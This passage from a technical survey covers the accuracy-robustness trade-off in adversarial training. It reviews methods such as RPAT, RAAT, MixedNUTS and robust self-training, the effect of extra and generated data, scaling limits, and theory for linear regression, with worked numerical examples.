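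In the reported results, a γ of 0.8 gave higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD than equal weighting of the two losses, but accuracy was much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with γ = 0.8 had 86.6% clean accuracy and 74.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 82.4% and 47.0% for equal weighting. An appendix lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 35.2%. With γ = 0.9, clean accuracy was 90.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 24.7%.

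The PGD figures are almost certainly misleading. Quadrupling the attack budget to 32/255 lowered accuracy under PGD only from 74.4% to 70.3%, and Athalye and colleagues list an attack that barely improves with a larger budget among their warning signs. Xue and colleagues cite good results under Square, an attack that uses no gradients, as evidence that the gradients aren't misleading. But a normally trained network also kept 70.3% accuracy under Square, so the test was too weak to show this.

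Measured by AutoAttack, Xue and colleagues' method gains clean accuracy but loses robustness. Waseda and colleagues got 83.8% clean and 42.4% robust accuracy from plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18, and TRADES with a small β covers the same range. Xue and colleagues' method also beat equal weighting on networks that had been adversarially pretrained, but their AutoAttack results don't indicate a better trade-off.

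### Smoother outputs and weaker attacks

Several methods are based on the assumption that adversarial training treats some images too strictly. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compared the class scores that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 gave CIFAR-10 images before and after an attack. The scores changed less for images on which the attack succeeded than for those on which it failed. In a normally trained network, they changed more for images on which the attack succeeded.

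Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training fits the failed images too well, making the model's outputs on them so constant that those outputs no longer help place the decision boundary. A simpler explanation for their measurement is that an image near the boundary needs only a small change in its scores to get a different label, so successful attacks should often involve small changes. The result shows that the boundary is too close to these images, but not that overly constant outputs are the cause.

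Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty that makes the output change in proportion to the alteration. If the full attack lowers a class score from 5 to 3, half of it should lower the score to 4. In symbols, with h for the model's scores or internal features and Δ for the full alteration:

‖h(x + αΔ) − h(x)‖ = α ‖h(x + Δ) − h(x)‖, for every α from 0 to 1

TRADES penalises the size of the change in the model's output between x and x + Δ, while this condition restricts only how evenly that change is spread. A large but evenly spread change can satisfy it perfectly, so RPAT still needs an ordinary adversarial loss to keep the predicted label correct.

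Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Robust Alignment* that some attacks in training are unnecessary. They identified "boundary" images, which the model classifies correctly but can misclassify under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening or removing the attacks on these images during training hardly affected robustness, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the hardest CIFAR-10 images raise clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy.

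The resulting method, RAAT, uses a small, fixed budget for boundary images. It also takes two augmented versions of an image, such as different crops, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions pixel by pixel. The loss then penalizes any difference between the prediction for this blend and the same blend of the predictions for the two unattacked versions.

Wang and Liu report that RPAT raised clean and robust accuracy together and beat 12 recent methods, and the RAAT paper reports the same against 14. Both papers tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Gains in both accuracies at once would mean a better trade-off curve. The boundary-image experiment makes this more plausible for RAAT, because clean accuracy rose without a matching loss of robustness and the result did not depend on the new penalty.

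### Separate networks for the two aims

*Generalist++* by Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trains one network on clean images and an identical one on attacked images, instead of combining two losses in one network. At each step, a third, "global" network moves 0.1% of the way towards the weighted average of their weights. After an initial period, both networks regularly restart from the global one, and only the global network is used after training. A version with three networks besides the global one also covers ℓ2 attacks.

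Training a separate network for each task allows each its own learning rate, optimiser and data augmentation, but does not fully avoid conflicting gradients. If both networks restarted from the same weights after every step and used plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, averaging their weights would be the same as averaging their gradients. Any advantage of separate training must therefore come from the different settings or from taking more than one step between averages. Wang, Mo and colleagues prove that the averaged network has a lower expected error if the separate networks are well trained, and report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods.

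MixedNUTS mixes the class probabilities of two existing classifiers, one robust and one ordinary, without any new training. In a simple mixture, the ordinary classifier can override the robust one under attack because it is often very confident and wrong. Robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, so MixedNUTS exaggerates this difference in confidence before mixing.

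In a simplified example, the picture shows a cat, and the robust classifier has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. The exaggeration triples the robust classifier's log-odds.

| Image | Robust classifier's probability of "cat", before → after exaggeration | Ordinary classifier's probability | Simple mixture | Mixture after exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.45 → 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
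| Attacked | 0.70 → 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

With exaggeration, the mixture classifies both the clean and the attacked input correctly. The ordinary classifier determines the output on the clean input, where the robust classifier has low confidence, and the robust classifier determines it on the attacked input.

Mixing can shift the trade-off curve because it draws on a second, more accurate network. The most accurate robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is a mixture of this general kind. Each prediction requires running both networks, so a fair comparison would be with a single robust network of the same total size. The evaluation must also attack the whole mixture, because attacking only one of the networks would overstate the mixture's robustness.

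### Finding anomalies in video

In video anomaly detection, a model scores how abnormal each frame looks, but the training labels often show only whether a whole video contains an anomaly. The usual loss compares this label with the highest frame score. Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) point out in *FrameShield* that this makes the attacks used in training too weak. If three frames score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, the gradient passes only through the first, so the attack changes only that frame, whereas a real attacker can change all three.

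A penalty like the one in TRADES would solve this problem, because it compares each frame's score with and without an attack and needs no frame labels. But it treats the model's own prediction as correct, so a wrong prediction that the attack doesn't change gets no penalty, as in the last row of the numerical example. This matters here because existing detectors are often barely better than chance at locating the abnormal part of a video.

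Nafez and colleagues therefore made training labels in two ways. They used a normally trained model's predictions as labels for the real abnormal videos, and they created artificial anomalies by distorting moving regions of normal videos, so they knew exactly which frames were abnormal. They then trained adversarially with an ordinary classification loss. They report large gains in robustness with competitive performance on clean data, but their abstract gives the average gain as 71.0% and their introduction gives it as about 53%.

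### Recognising places

Visual place recognition estimates where a camera is by finding the most similar picture in a database of known locations. Its usual measure, R@1, is the percentage of queries whose top match shows the right place. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, 2026) found that two leading models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, fell to an R@1 of at most 0.2% under an attack of only 1/255.

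Their method fine-tunes a released model with three terms. The first is the model's original loss on clean images. The second requires an attacked query to rank its least similar correct match above the nearest wrong ones. The third is the anchor:

‖ f(x′) − f₀(x) ‖²

Here f(x′) is the new model's description of the attacked picture, and f₀(x) is the original model's description of the clean one. The anchor resembles the TRADES penalty, but the original model is frozen, so training cannot reduce the anchor term by damaging the clean description. Waseda and colleagues use the stop-gradient for the same purpose.

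Kira and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of at most five points of clean R@1 on their validation data. No version of plain adversarial training met this limit, but anchored fine-tuning did, and it raised robust R@1 from zero to 47.3% for SuperVLAD and 55.3% for BoQ. They tuned the method only on SuperVLAD, so the BoQ result is good evidence that it works beyond that model.

The drop in clean R@1 exceeded the five-point limit on some of the test data, reaching 24 points on SPED and Nordland, two benchmarks where conditions differ greatly from those in training. A limit checked on validation data offers little protection under unfamiliar conditions.

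The comparison on the test sets suggests that anchored fine-tuning shifts part of the trade-off curve, whereas choosing a saved model by its clean loss only selects a point on it. Against an attack of 2/255, anchored fine-tuning was as robust as the most robust version of plain adversarial training, and its clean R@1 was about ten points higher. Against an attack of 4/255, it was 6 to 9 points less robust but still had higher clean R@1, so which method is better there depends on how likely such an attack is.

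## Robust self-training and the use of extra data

If a shortage of data causes part of the trade-off, more data should reduce it, but people have to label the extra images. Robust self-training avoids most of that work by using unlabelled images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed the method in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and Uesato and colleagues published a very similar one at the same time.

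Robust self-training relies on two facts. Robustness requires a model's output to stay the same near each input, which can be checked without the correct label. A normally trained classifier is easy to attack, but it labels unaltered images very accurately.

### The algorithm

Carmon and colleagues' version for CIFAR-10 works as follows:

1. Train a normal classifier on the 50,000 labelled images. Theirs had 96.0% clean accuracy.
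2. Use it to label 500,000 more images. These machine-made labels are known as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on all 550,000 images with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as correct. Half of every batch comes from the labelled images, so each pseudo-labelled image counts a tenth as much as a labelled one.

Any robust training loss can replace TRADES in the last step. Raghunathan and colleagues write the general loss as a weighted sum of four parts:

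α · (clean loss, labelled) + β · (robust loss, labelled) + γ · (clean loss, pseudo-labelled) + λ · (robust loss, pseudo-labelled)

### Why agreeing with the normal model protects clean accuracy

In Raghunathan and colleagues' regression example, the true values of the first two weights are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ have variances 1 and 10. Normal training sets both weights to 0, which gives a clean error of 1. Adding one training point raises that error to 2.75.

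A few additions turn this into an example of robust self-training. Suppose the third weight is 1, which the model can learn from the labelled example (0, 0, 1), and the attacker can add c(1, 1, −1) to any input, where c is between −0.1 and 0.1. This never changes the true output, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The model's output is unchanged only if θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.

Many pairs of weights meet this condition. Adversarial training picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, (0.5, 0.5). Robust self-training instead picks the pair that minimises the average squared difference between its predictions and the normal model's on unlabelled inputs. This difference is θ₁² + 10θ₂², which is smallest at θ₁ = 10/11 and θ₂ = 1/11.

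| Training | θ₁ and θ₂ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1.17 (if x₁ is normally distributed) |
| Adversarial | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the unlabelled inputs, x₂ varies much more than x₁. Changing θ₂ would therefore move the predictions further from the normal model's than changing θ₁ by the same amount, so the method makes most of the necessary change in θ₁.

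### The theorem

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never increases clean error in linear regression without noise. Let θ* be the true weights and θₙ any weights that fit the labelled data exactly, such as those from normal training. Robust self-training chooses the weights θ that minimise

E[ (xᵀθ − xᵀθₙ)² ]

under two conditions: θ must fit every labelled example exactly, and its output must not change under any allowed alteration of any input. The theorem has two parts:

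clean error of robust self-training ≤ clean error of θₙ

robust error of robust self-training = clean error of robust self-training

Their proof is algebraic, but the first part amounts to Pythagoras' theorem. Measure the squared distance between two sets of weights by the average squared difference between their predictions. The clean error of a model is then its squared distance from θ*. The weights that meet both conditions form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, and θ* lies in it. Robust self-training picks the point of this set closest to θₙ, so the lines from that point to θₙ and to θ* meet at a right angle:

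clean error of θₙ = (squared distance from θₙ to the chosen weights) + clean error of the chosen weights

In the example, 1 = 0.91 + 0.09. The squared distance cannot be negative, so the chosen weights cannot have a higher clean error than θₙ. The second part holds because an attack changes neither the true output nor the model's output, so it cannot raise the loss.

The theorem depends on three assumptions besides linearity:

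- **No noise.** With noisy labels, θ* no longer fits the labelled data, so it lies outside the set. If noise changed the label in the example from 1 to 3, the third weight would be 3 and the stability condition would become θ₁ + θ₂ = 3. Errors in the first two weights would then add 3.7 to the clean error after robust self-training, compared with 1 after normal training.
- **Consistent alterations.** No allowed alteration may change the true output. An ordinary norm-bounded attack on a linear regression violates this assumption, because it can change each input value separately, and only a model with all its weights at zero would be unaffected.
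- **A known input distribution.** The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs. If a small or unrepresentative sample suggested that x₁ and x₂ varied equally, the method would choose (0.5, 0.5), and the clean error would be 2.75 again.

Robust self-training can still help when the assumptions don't hold exactly. In a simulation of the staircase problem with noisy labels, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* found that using it with 1,000 unlabelled inputs removed most of the gap in clean error.

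The guarantee is for regression, but Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. These are neural networks with a different loss, so good results on them support the general idea but do not confirm the theorem.

### Experiments with unlabelled images

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. Most of the collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier to find the 50,000 best candidates for each class, and excluded any close to a test image.

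Raghunathan and colleagues used the same images to compare several training methods on WideResNet-28-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | 500,000 extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Normal self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Plain adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with plain adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
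| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Penalty on output changes only, without pseudo-labels | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Robust self-training raised both standard and robust accuracy, whichever robust loss it used. Carmon and colleagues trained the network that used TRADES, and its robust accuracy fell to 62.5% when they tuned the attack against it. These tests predate AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower.

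With the extra images, the trade-off became smaller but did not disappear. Plain adversarial training without them lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. With them, the loss was 4.6 points compared with normal self-training, which is the fair baseline because it also benefits from the extra images.

The last row of the table is good evidence that the pseudo-labels help protect clean accuracy. The network in that row was trained on the same extra images, but only to keep its outputs stable under attack, and its clean accuracy was no better than that of TRADES without extra data. Clean accuracy was higher when training also used the normal model's labels.

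With smaller budgets, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than normal training. On a smaller network, WideResNet-40-2, normal training reached 94.6%. With a budget of 2/255, adversarial training reached 92.7% and robust self-training 95.2%. Robust self-training also had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training, at 83.5% compared with 77.9%. However, the normal model had no extra images. In the larger network, adding them to normal training raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points, more than the 0.6-point lead here, so this result doesn't show that training for robustness no longer lowers clean accuracy.

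Raghunathan and colleagues also reduced the labelled set to as little as a tenth of CIFAR-10 while keeping all the unlabelled images. With small perturbation budgets, robust self-training had a lower clean error than normal training at every labelled-set size. It helped most when labels were scarce, which was also when adversarial training did the most harm. Compared with adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the smallest sets and 5 on the largest.

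Robust self-training also worked against an attacker who rotates images by up to 30 degrees and shifts them by up to about a tenth of their width. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised these figures further, to 75.1% and 95.8%. There was no trade-off to remove here, so the gain probably comes from the extra data.

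### How good the labels and images must be

Carmon and colleagues measured the harm from imperfect pseudo-labels on SVHN, which has 73,000 main training images and 531,000 easier extra ones. They removed the labels from the extra images and then restored them for comparison, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
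| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels raised standard and robust accuracy by only 0.4 points each, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with 8,000 labels and the 500,000 unlabelled images had higher robust accuracy than networks trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images.

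Carmon and colleagues use Schmidt and colleagues' simple model of two Gaussian clouds to show why wrong pseudo-labels do so little harm. In this model, a classifier can multiply each input by its label and use the average as its weights. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the wrong ones cancel half of the right ones, so the average is about a third as long as it would be with correct labels but points in roughly the same direction. Only the direction affects a linear classifier's decisions, and more inputs make the direction more precise. Carmon and colleagues prove that in this model, the extra examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled.

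Irrelevant images are more of a problem. If only half the unlabelled inputs come from either cloud, the method needs about four times as many in total. On CIFAR-10, though, robust accuracy improved noticeably even when half the added images were irrelevant.

### Generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it over offensive content. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced the collected images with generated ones. They trained a normal classifier and an image generator on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, used the classifier to label the generated images, and then trained a robust network on real and generated images together. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already reported that generated images help adversarial training.

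Even very crude synthetic images helped training. Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of each class and drew a million samples, which look like coloured blurs. Adding these samples raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points when real images made up 80% of each batch.

The best generator in "Improving Robustness using Generated Data" was a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise step by step. A classifier trained with its images reached 66.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, nine percentage points above the previous best without outside data.

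The regression theorem may explain why images generated from the training set can add something to it. In the theorem, unlabelled inputs serve only to show where inputs lie and how they vary. A good generator can supply this information by filling the gaps between training images. Gowal and colleagues' conditions for success are similar: the normal classifier must be accurate, and the generator must be able to produce every kind of realistic image while rarely producing ones that fool the classifier.

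Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model that generates images of a requested class, so they didn't need a classifier to label the images. With 50 million generated images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy, compared with 88.7% and 66.1% for Gowal and colleagues' network of the same design.

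### Separating data from compute

The best results combine more images with larger networks and longer training, so they don't show how much each contributes. Wang and colleagues also changed these factors one at a time on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies below are measured under AutoAttack.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From no generated images to 1 million | 84.6% → 91.1% | 54.4% → 63.4% |
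| From 1 million generated images to 50 million | 91.1% → 91.2% | 63.4% → 64.5% |
| From 400 epochs to 2,400, with 20 million images | 91.3% → 92.6% | 63.7% → 67.3% |
| From WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, with 1 million images | 91.1% → 92.0% | 63.4% → 65.5% |

The first million images helped by far the most, and they added no training time because each epoch still used 50,000 images in total. This is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes much of the loss in clean accuracy. Beyond a million images, longer training and a larger network helped more than adding more images did.

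Longer training helps only if there is enough data. Without generated images, doubling the number of epochs lowered clean accuracy from 84.4% to 83.6% and robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%, even with early stopping. Generated images also prevented robust overfitting. Without them, robust accuracy fell by nine points between its peak and the end of training, but with 500,000 or more generated images, it did not fall noticeably.

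Image quality also mattered. Wang and colleagues measured it by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Training with a million poor images (FID 35.5) gave 88.9% clean and 57.8% robust accuracy, well below the results with good images but still better than with no generated images.

The extra data also changed the effect of β in TRADES, making a high value harder to justify. With a million generated images, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1% and raised robust accuracy by only one point. Raising it to 8 lowered clean accuracy by another 0.9 points without improving robustness.

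### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas to more than 200 CIFAR-10 training runs, with networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and 5 million to 100 million generated images. For perfectly realistic images, one formula predicts the TRADES loss on the test set from the number of parameters N and the number of images D:

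loss = 0.48 + 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23

Larger networks and more images shrink the last two terms but not the 0.48, which limits robust accuracy to about 90%. Halving both terms takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, and therefore over 350 times as much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy this way would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024.

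The formulas also showed that Wang and colleagues' largest network was too large for its training budget. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size on more images and reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about a point higher than the larger network. With more compute and 500 million images, they reached 73.7%.

Clean accuracy rose only from 93.3% in Wang and colleagues' best network to 93.7% in this one, while robust accuracy rose by three points. Ordinary training reaches over 95% clean accuracy with far less data, so a gap remained, and scaling up this design had nearly stopped narrowing it.

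Later progress has come partly from other changes, such as adding the MeanSparse filter to this network. Wu and colleagues' transformer leads by two points in clean accuracy, which suggests that network design matters too, though only a comparison with equal data and compute could confirm this.

The predicted limit of 90% may come from the attack itself. Three people on Bartoldson and colleagues' team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Average human accuracy was 90.5%, assuming that people would get all the other test images right. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else.

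This study is small, and the participants also misclassified some of the unaltered images. It still casts doubt on the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true label. The theorem for robust self-training depends on the same assumption, so when an attack changes the true label, extra data cannot be expected to remove the trade-off.

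## Regression: the trade-off when the output is a number

When a model predicts a number, an attack nearly always changes the true answer a little. A house with slightly more floor space is worth slightly more, so a good model should predict a higher price when the recorded floor space goes up. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, noted that the provable defences then available for classifiers relied on the output staying exactly the same near each input, and saw no obvious way to adapt them to regression.

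Regression also has no decision boundary. A classifier's answer stays right until an attack pushes the input over a boundary, but *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) points out that a regression model has no such margin. Any change in its output can therefore add error, though a small change adds only a small error.

With squared error, an attack raises the loss more when the prediction was already wrong. Moving a prediction 0.5 further from the target raises the loss from 0 to 0.25 if the prediction was perfect, but from 1 to 2.25 if it was off by 1. Noise in the targets therefore makes attacks more damaging, even though the attacker doesn't control the noise.

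### The worst case for a linear model

A linear model with weights θ predicts xᵀθ, so an alteration δ changes its prediction by δᵀθ. Within a budget of ε, the largest possible change is ε‖θ‖∗, where ‖θ‖∗ is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of δᵀθ for any δ of size 1. Against an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is the ordinary length of the weights. Against an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of their absolute values. The attacker can push the prediction up or down by this amount and chooses whichever direction leads away from y:

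max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − (x + δ)ᵀθ)² = ( |y − xᵀθ| + ε‖θ‖∗ )²

For example, let θ = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and y = 1.5. The model predicts 1, so its error is 0.5. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker changes the input to (0.9, 1.1), where the model predicts 0.7. The error is now 0.8, which is 0.5 + 0.1 × (2 + 1).

Haldar and Song (2023) show in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* that the one-step FGSM attack finds this worst case for a linear regression. The formula is also convex in θ, so training can find the best weights. A trade-off here therefore cannot be explained by weak attacks or failed optimisation, which complicate the evidence on neural networks.

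Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate both risks for independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1. Let θ₀ be the true weights and σ² the variance of the noise in the outputs. Leaving out a scaling factor, the risks under an ℓ2 attack are:

clean risk = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

robust risk = clean risk + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖ · √(clean risk)

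The second line comes from squaring the worst-case error and averaging. The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable.

Suppose the true weights θ₀ have length 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and the budget is 0.5. For any given length, the best weights point in the same direction as θ₀, because those are closest to it, so we only need to choose their length.

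| Length of the weights (true length = 1) | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Robust risk is lowest when the weights are 0.73 of their true size. Compared with the true weights, these weights lower robust risk by 12% and raise clean risk by 29%. Shrinking the weights slightly lowers robust risk with little increase in clean risk, because clean risk rises with the square of the shrinkage while robust risk at first falls in proportion to it. With a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the most robust weights are 0.96 of their true size and add only 0.002 to the clean risk.

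In Kumano's classification problem, shrinking every weight by the same factor changed no decisions. In regression it changes every prediction.

The trade-off in this example also requires noise in the outputs. If σ were 0, the true weights would minimize both clean and robust risk for any budget below about 0.80.

All of this depends on comparing the attacked prediction with the original y. If y moved with the input, as in the self-consistent error that Pang and colleagues proposed for classifiers, an attack could add at most ε‖θ₀ − θ‖ to the error, and the true weights would be best for both accuracy and robustness. The right comparison depends on the threat. Falsifying a sensor reading doesn't change the quantity being measured, so y should stay fixed, but y should move if the quantity itself changes.

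### Ridge regression and the lasso

Shrinking weights is an old idea in statistics, and the worst-case loss resembles two standard ways of doing it. With r for the clean error y − xᵀθ, the loss expands to:

r² + 2ε|r| · ‖θ‖∗ + ε²‖θ‖∗²

Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector to r². The lasso adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks should therefore behave like ridge regression, and training against ℓ∞ attacks like the lasso.

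*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) compared adversarial training with the lasso and ridge regression on records of 442 diabetes patients. The models used ten measurements, such as age, body mass index and blood pressure, to predict how far the disease had progressed after a year. As the attack budget grew, the adversarially trained weights followed much the same paths as under the lasso or ridge regression, and training against ℓ∞ attacks set some weights to exactly zero.

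Training against ℓ2 attacks matched ridge regression less closely. The ridge weights shrank gradually as the penalty increased, while the adversarially trained weights all reached zero at an attack budget of about 0.3. The middle term of the expanded loss probably explains this. It grows with the length of the weight vector rather than the squared length, so its pull towards zero doesn't weaken as the weights shrink.

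Ribeiro and colleagues also prove that when a model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with any budget below some threshold fits the training data exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. Raghunathan and colleagues' example of harmful extra data relies on the same rule. Ridge regression and the lasso approach this solution only as their penalties go to zero. Raising the budget below the threshold therefore doesn't change the trained model or make it more robust.

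### The best attainable curve and the effect of sample size

Javanmard and colleagues also work out the lowest robust risk that a linear model can reach at each level of clean risk, given unlimited data and computing power. The best weights are always the true weights shrunk by some factor, whatever the relative importance of the two risks. In the example above, the lowest attainable robust risk falls from 0.90 at a clean risk of 0.25 to 0.79 at a clean risk of 0.32.

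Adversarial training approaches this curve as the number of training examples per weight grows. With fewer examples it falls short of the curve, and it can lower clean risk instead of raising it. Javanmard and colleagues calculated clean risk for different ratios of training examples to weights and checked the results in simulations. Small and moderate budgets lowered clean risk when there were fewer examples than weights. With ten examples per weight, small budgets made almost no difference and larger ones raised clean risk.

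Shrinkage explains this pattern. Suppose the model in the example has 100 weights and 200 training examples. Ordinary least squares fits some of the noise, which makes its weights too large, and its clean risk averages 0.50. Shrinking the weights by 20% lowers the average to 0.45. With 10,000 examples, least squares has a clean risk of 0.253, and the same shrinkage raises it to 0.292.

Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST. More data cannot remove the trade-off in this kind of regression, because the harm approaches a fixed level above zero. The robust self-training theorem avoids this only under the assumption that no allowed alteration changes the true output.

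Adversarial training also changes the model size at which error peaks. In ordinary regression, clean risk is highest when the model has about as many weights as training examples, and falls again as more weights are added. Javanmard and colleagues found the same peak after adversarial training, but larger perturbation budgets shifted it towards models with more weights per example. A model size that is bad for ordinary training may therefore be acceptable for adversarial training, and vice versa.

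### When robustness is nearly free

Real inputs differ in how much they vary. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, allow for this and for any attack norm. They prove that the weights that minimise

clean risk + ε²‖θ‖∗²

have a robust risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Against an ℓ2 attack, this is ridge regression with a penalty of ε². In the example above, it shrinks the weights to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 of their true size, and the robust risk is less than 1% above the minimum.

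Dohmatob and Scetbon call this model's extra clean risk the "free lunch" threshold. A model with that much extra clean risk can be nearly as robust as possible, but a more accurate one may have to give up some robustness, by an amount that depends on the data.

This example has 10,000 independent inputs and no noise. The k-th input has variance 1/k², so the later ones barely vary. The attacker can shift the input vector by up to 0.1 in ℓ2 norm, and a typical input vector has a length of about 1.3. The table compares the true weights with ridge regression for two sets of true weights.

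| Squared size of the k-th true weight | Model | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√k (slow decay) | True weights | 0 | 1.99 |
| 1/√k (slow decay) | Ridge regression | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| 1/k² (fast decay) | True weights | 0 | 0.016 |
| 1/k² (fast decay) | Ridge regression | 0.001 | 0.020 |

With slow decay, the perfectly accurate model does worse under attack than a model that always predicts zero, whose risk is 1.34. Thousands of the accurate model's weights are on inputs that barely vary. These weights add almost nothing to its accuracy, but the attacker can change those inputs as easily as any others. The inputs play the same role as the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described in images. Ridge regression shrinks these weights almost to zero, which cuts the robust risk by 95% and raises the clean risk by only about 1% of the output's variance.

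When the true weights decay quickly, they are both more accurate and more robust than the weights from ridge regression. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that accuracy and robustness conflict when the squared weights decay like 1/k or more slowly, in which case their sum grows without limit as the number of inputs increases. With faster decay, the sum stays bounded and accurate models are robust.

The norm of the attack matters too. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with variance 1, and weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The squared weights add up to only 1.64, so a small ℓ2 attack does little. But the weights add up to 9.8, so an ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 can move the output by 0.98, about three-quarters of its standard deviation.

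These results ignore constant factors, so "free" means only that robustness doesn't require a much larger clean risk. The Gaussian example would count as free, even though the robust risk is 0.90 with the true weights and 0.79 at best. Dohmatob and Scetbon confirmed their predictions only on simulated data. Real datasets with strongly correlated inputs may well have the slow kind of decay, but confirming this would require measuring each one.

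### A bound for every model

Neural networks are not linear, and their inputs aren't normally distributed. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves an inequality that needs neither assumption. Let R(f) be the clean risk of a model f and R_ε(f) its robust risk, with half the squared error as the loss. Then:

R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ (1/6) · max{ L_ε(f), E|Y − Y′|² }

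L_ε(f) measures how much the model's output can change near a typical input. It is the average over inputs X of the largest value of |f(X + Δ) − f(X)|² over all alterations Δ within the budget. The other term measures noise, because Y and Y′ are two outputs drawn independently for the same input.

The proof takes a few lines. The gap between f(X) and f(X + Δ) is the gap from f(X) to Y plus the gap from Y to f(X + Δ). The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so:

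|f(X + Δ) − f(X)|² ≤ 2|f(X) − Y|² + 2|f(X + Δ) − Y|²

If we divide by four, choose the worst Δ and average, we get R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ L_ε(f)/4. Two different outputs for the same input cannot both be close to f(X), so the same steps give E|Y − Y′|²/4 for the noise term. Bahmani's factor is 1/6 instead of 1/4 because the general version also compares different examples, which adds a third gap.

In words, if a model's output changes sharply near typical inputs, its predictions on the original and altered inputs cannot both be close to the truth. In the slow-decay example, the true weights have zero clean risk and L_ε is 1.99, so the robust risk must be at least 0.33 on Bahmani's scale, and it is 0.99.

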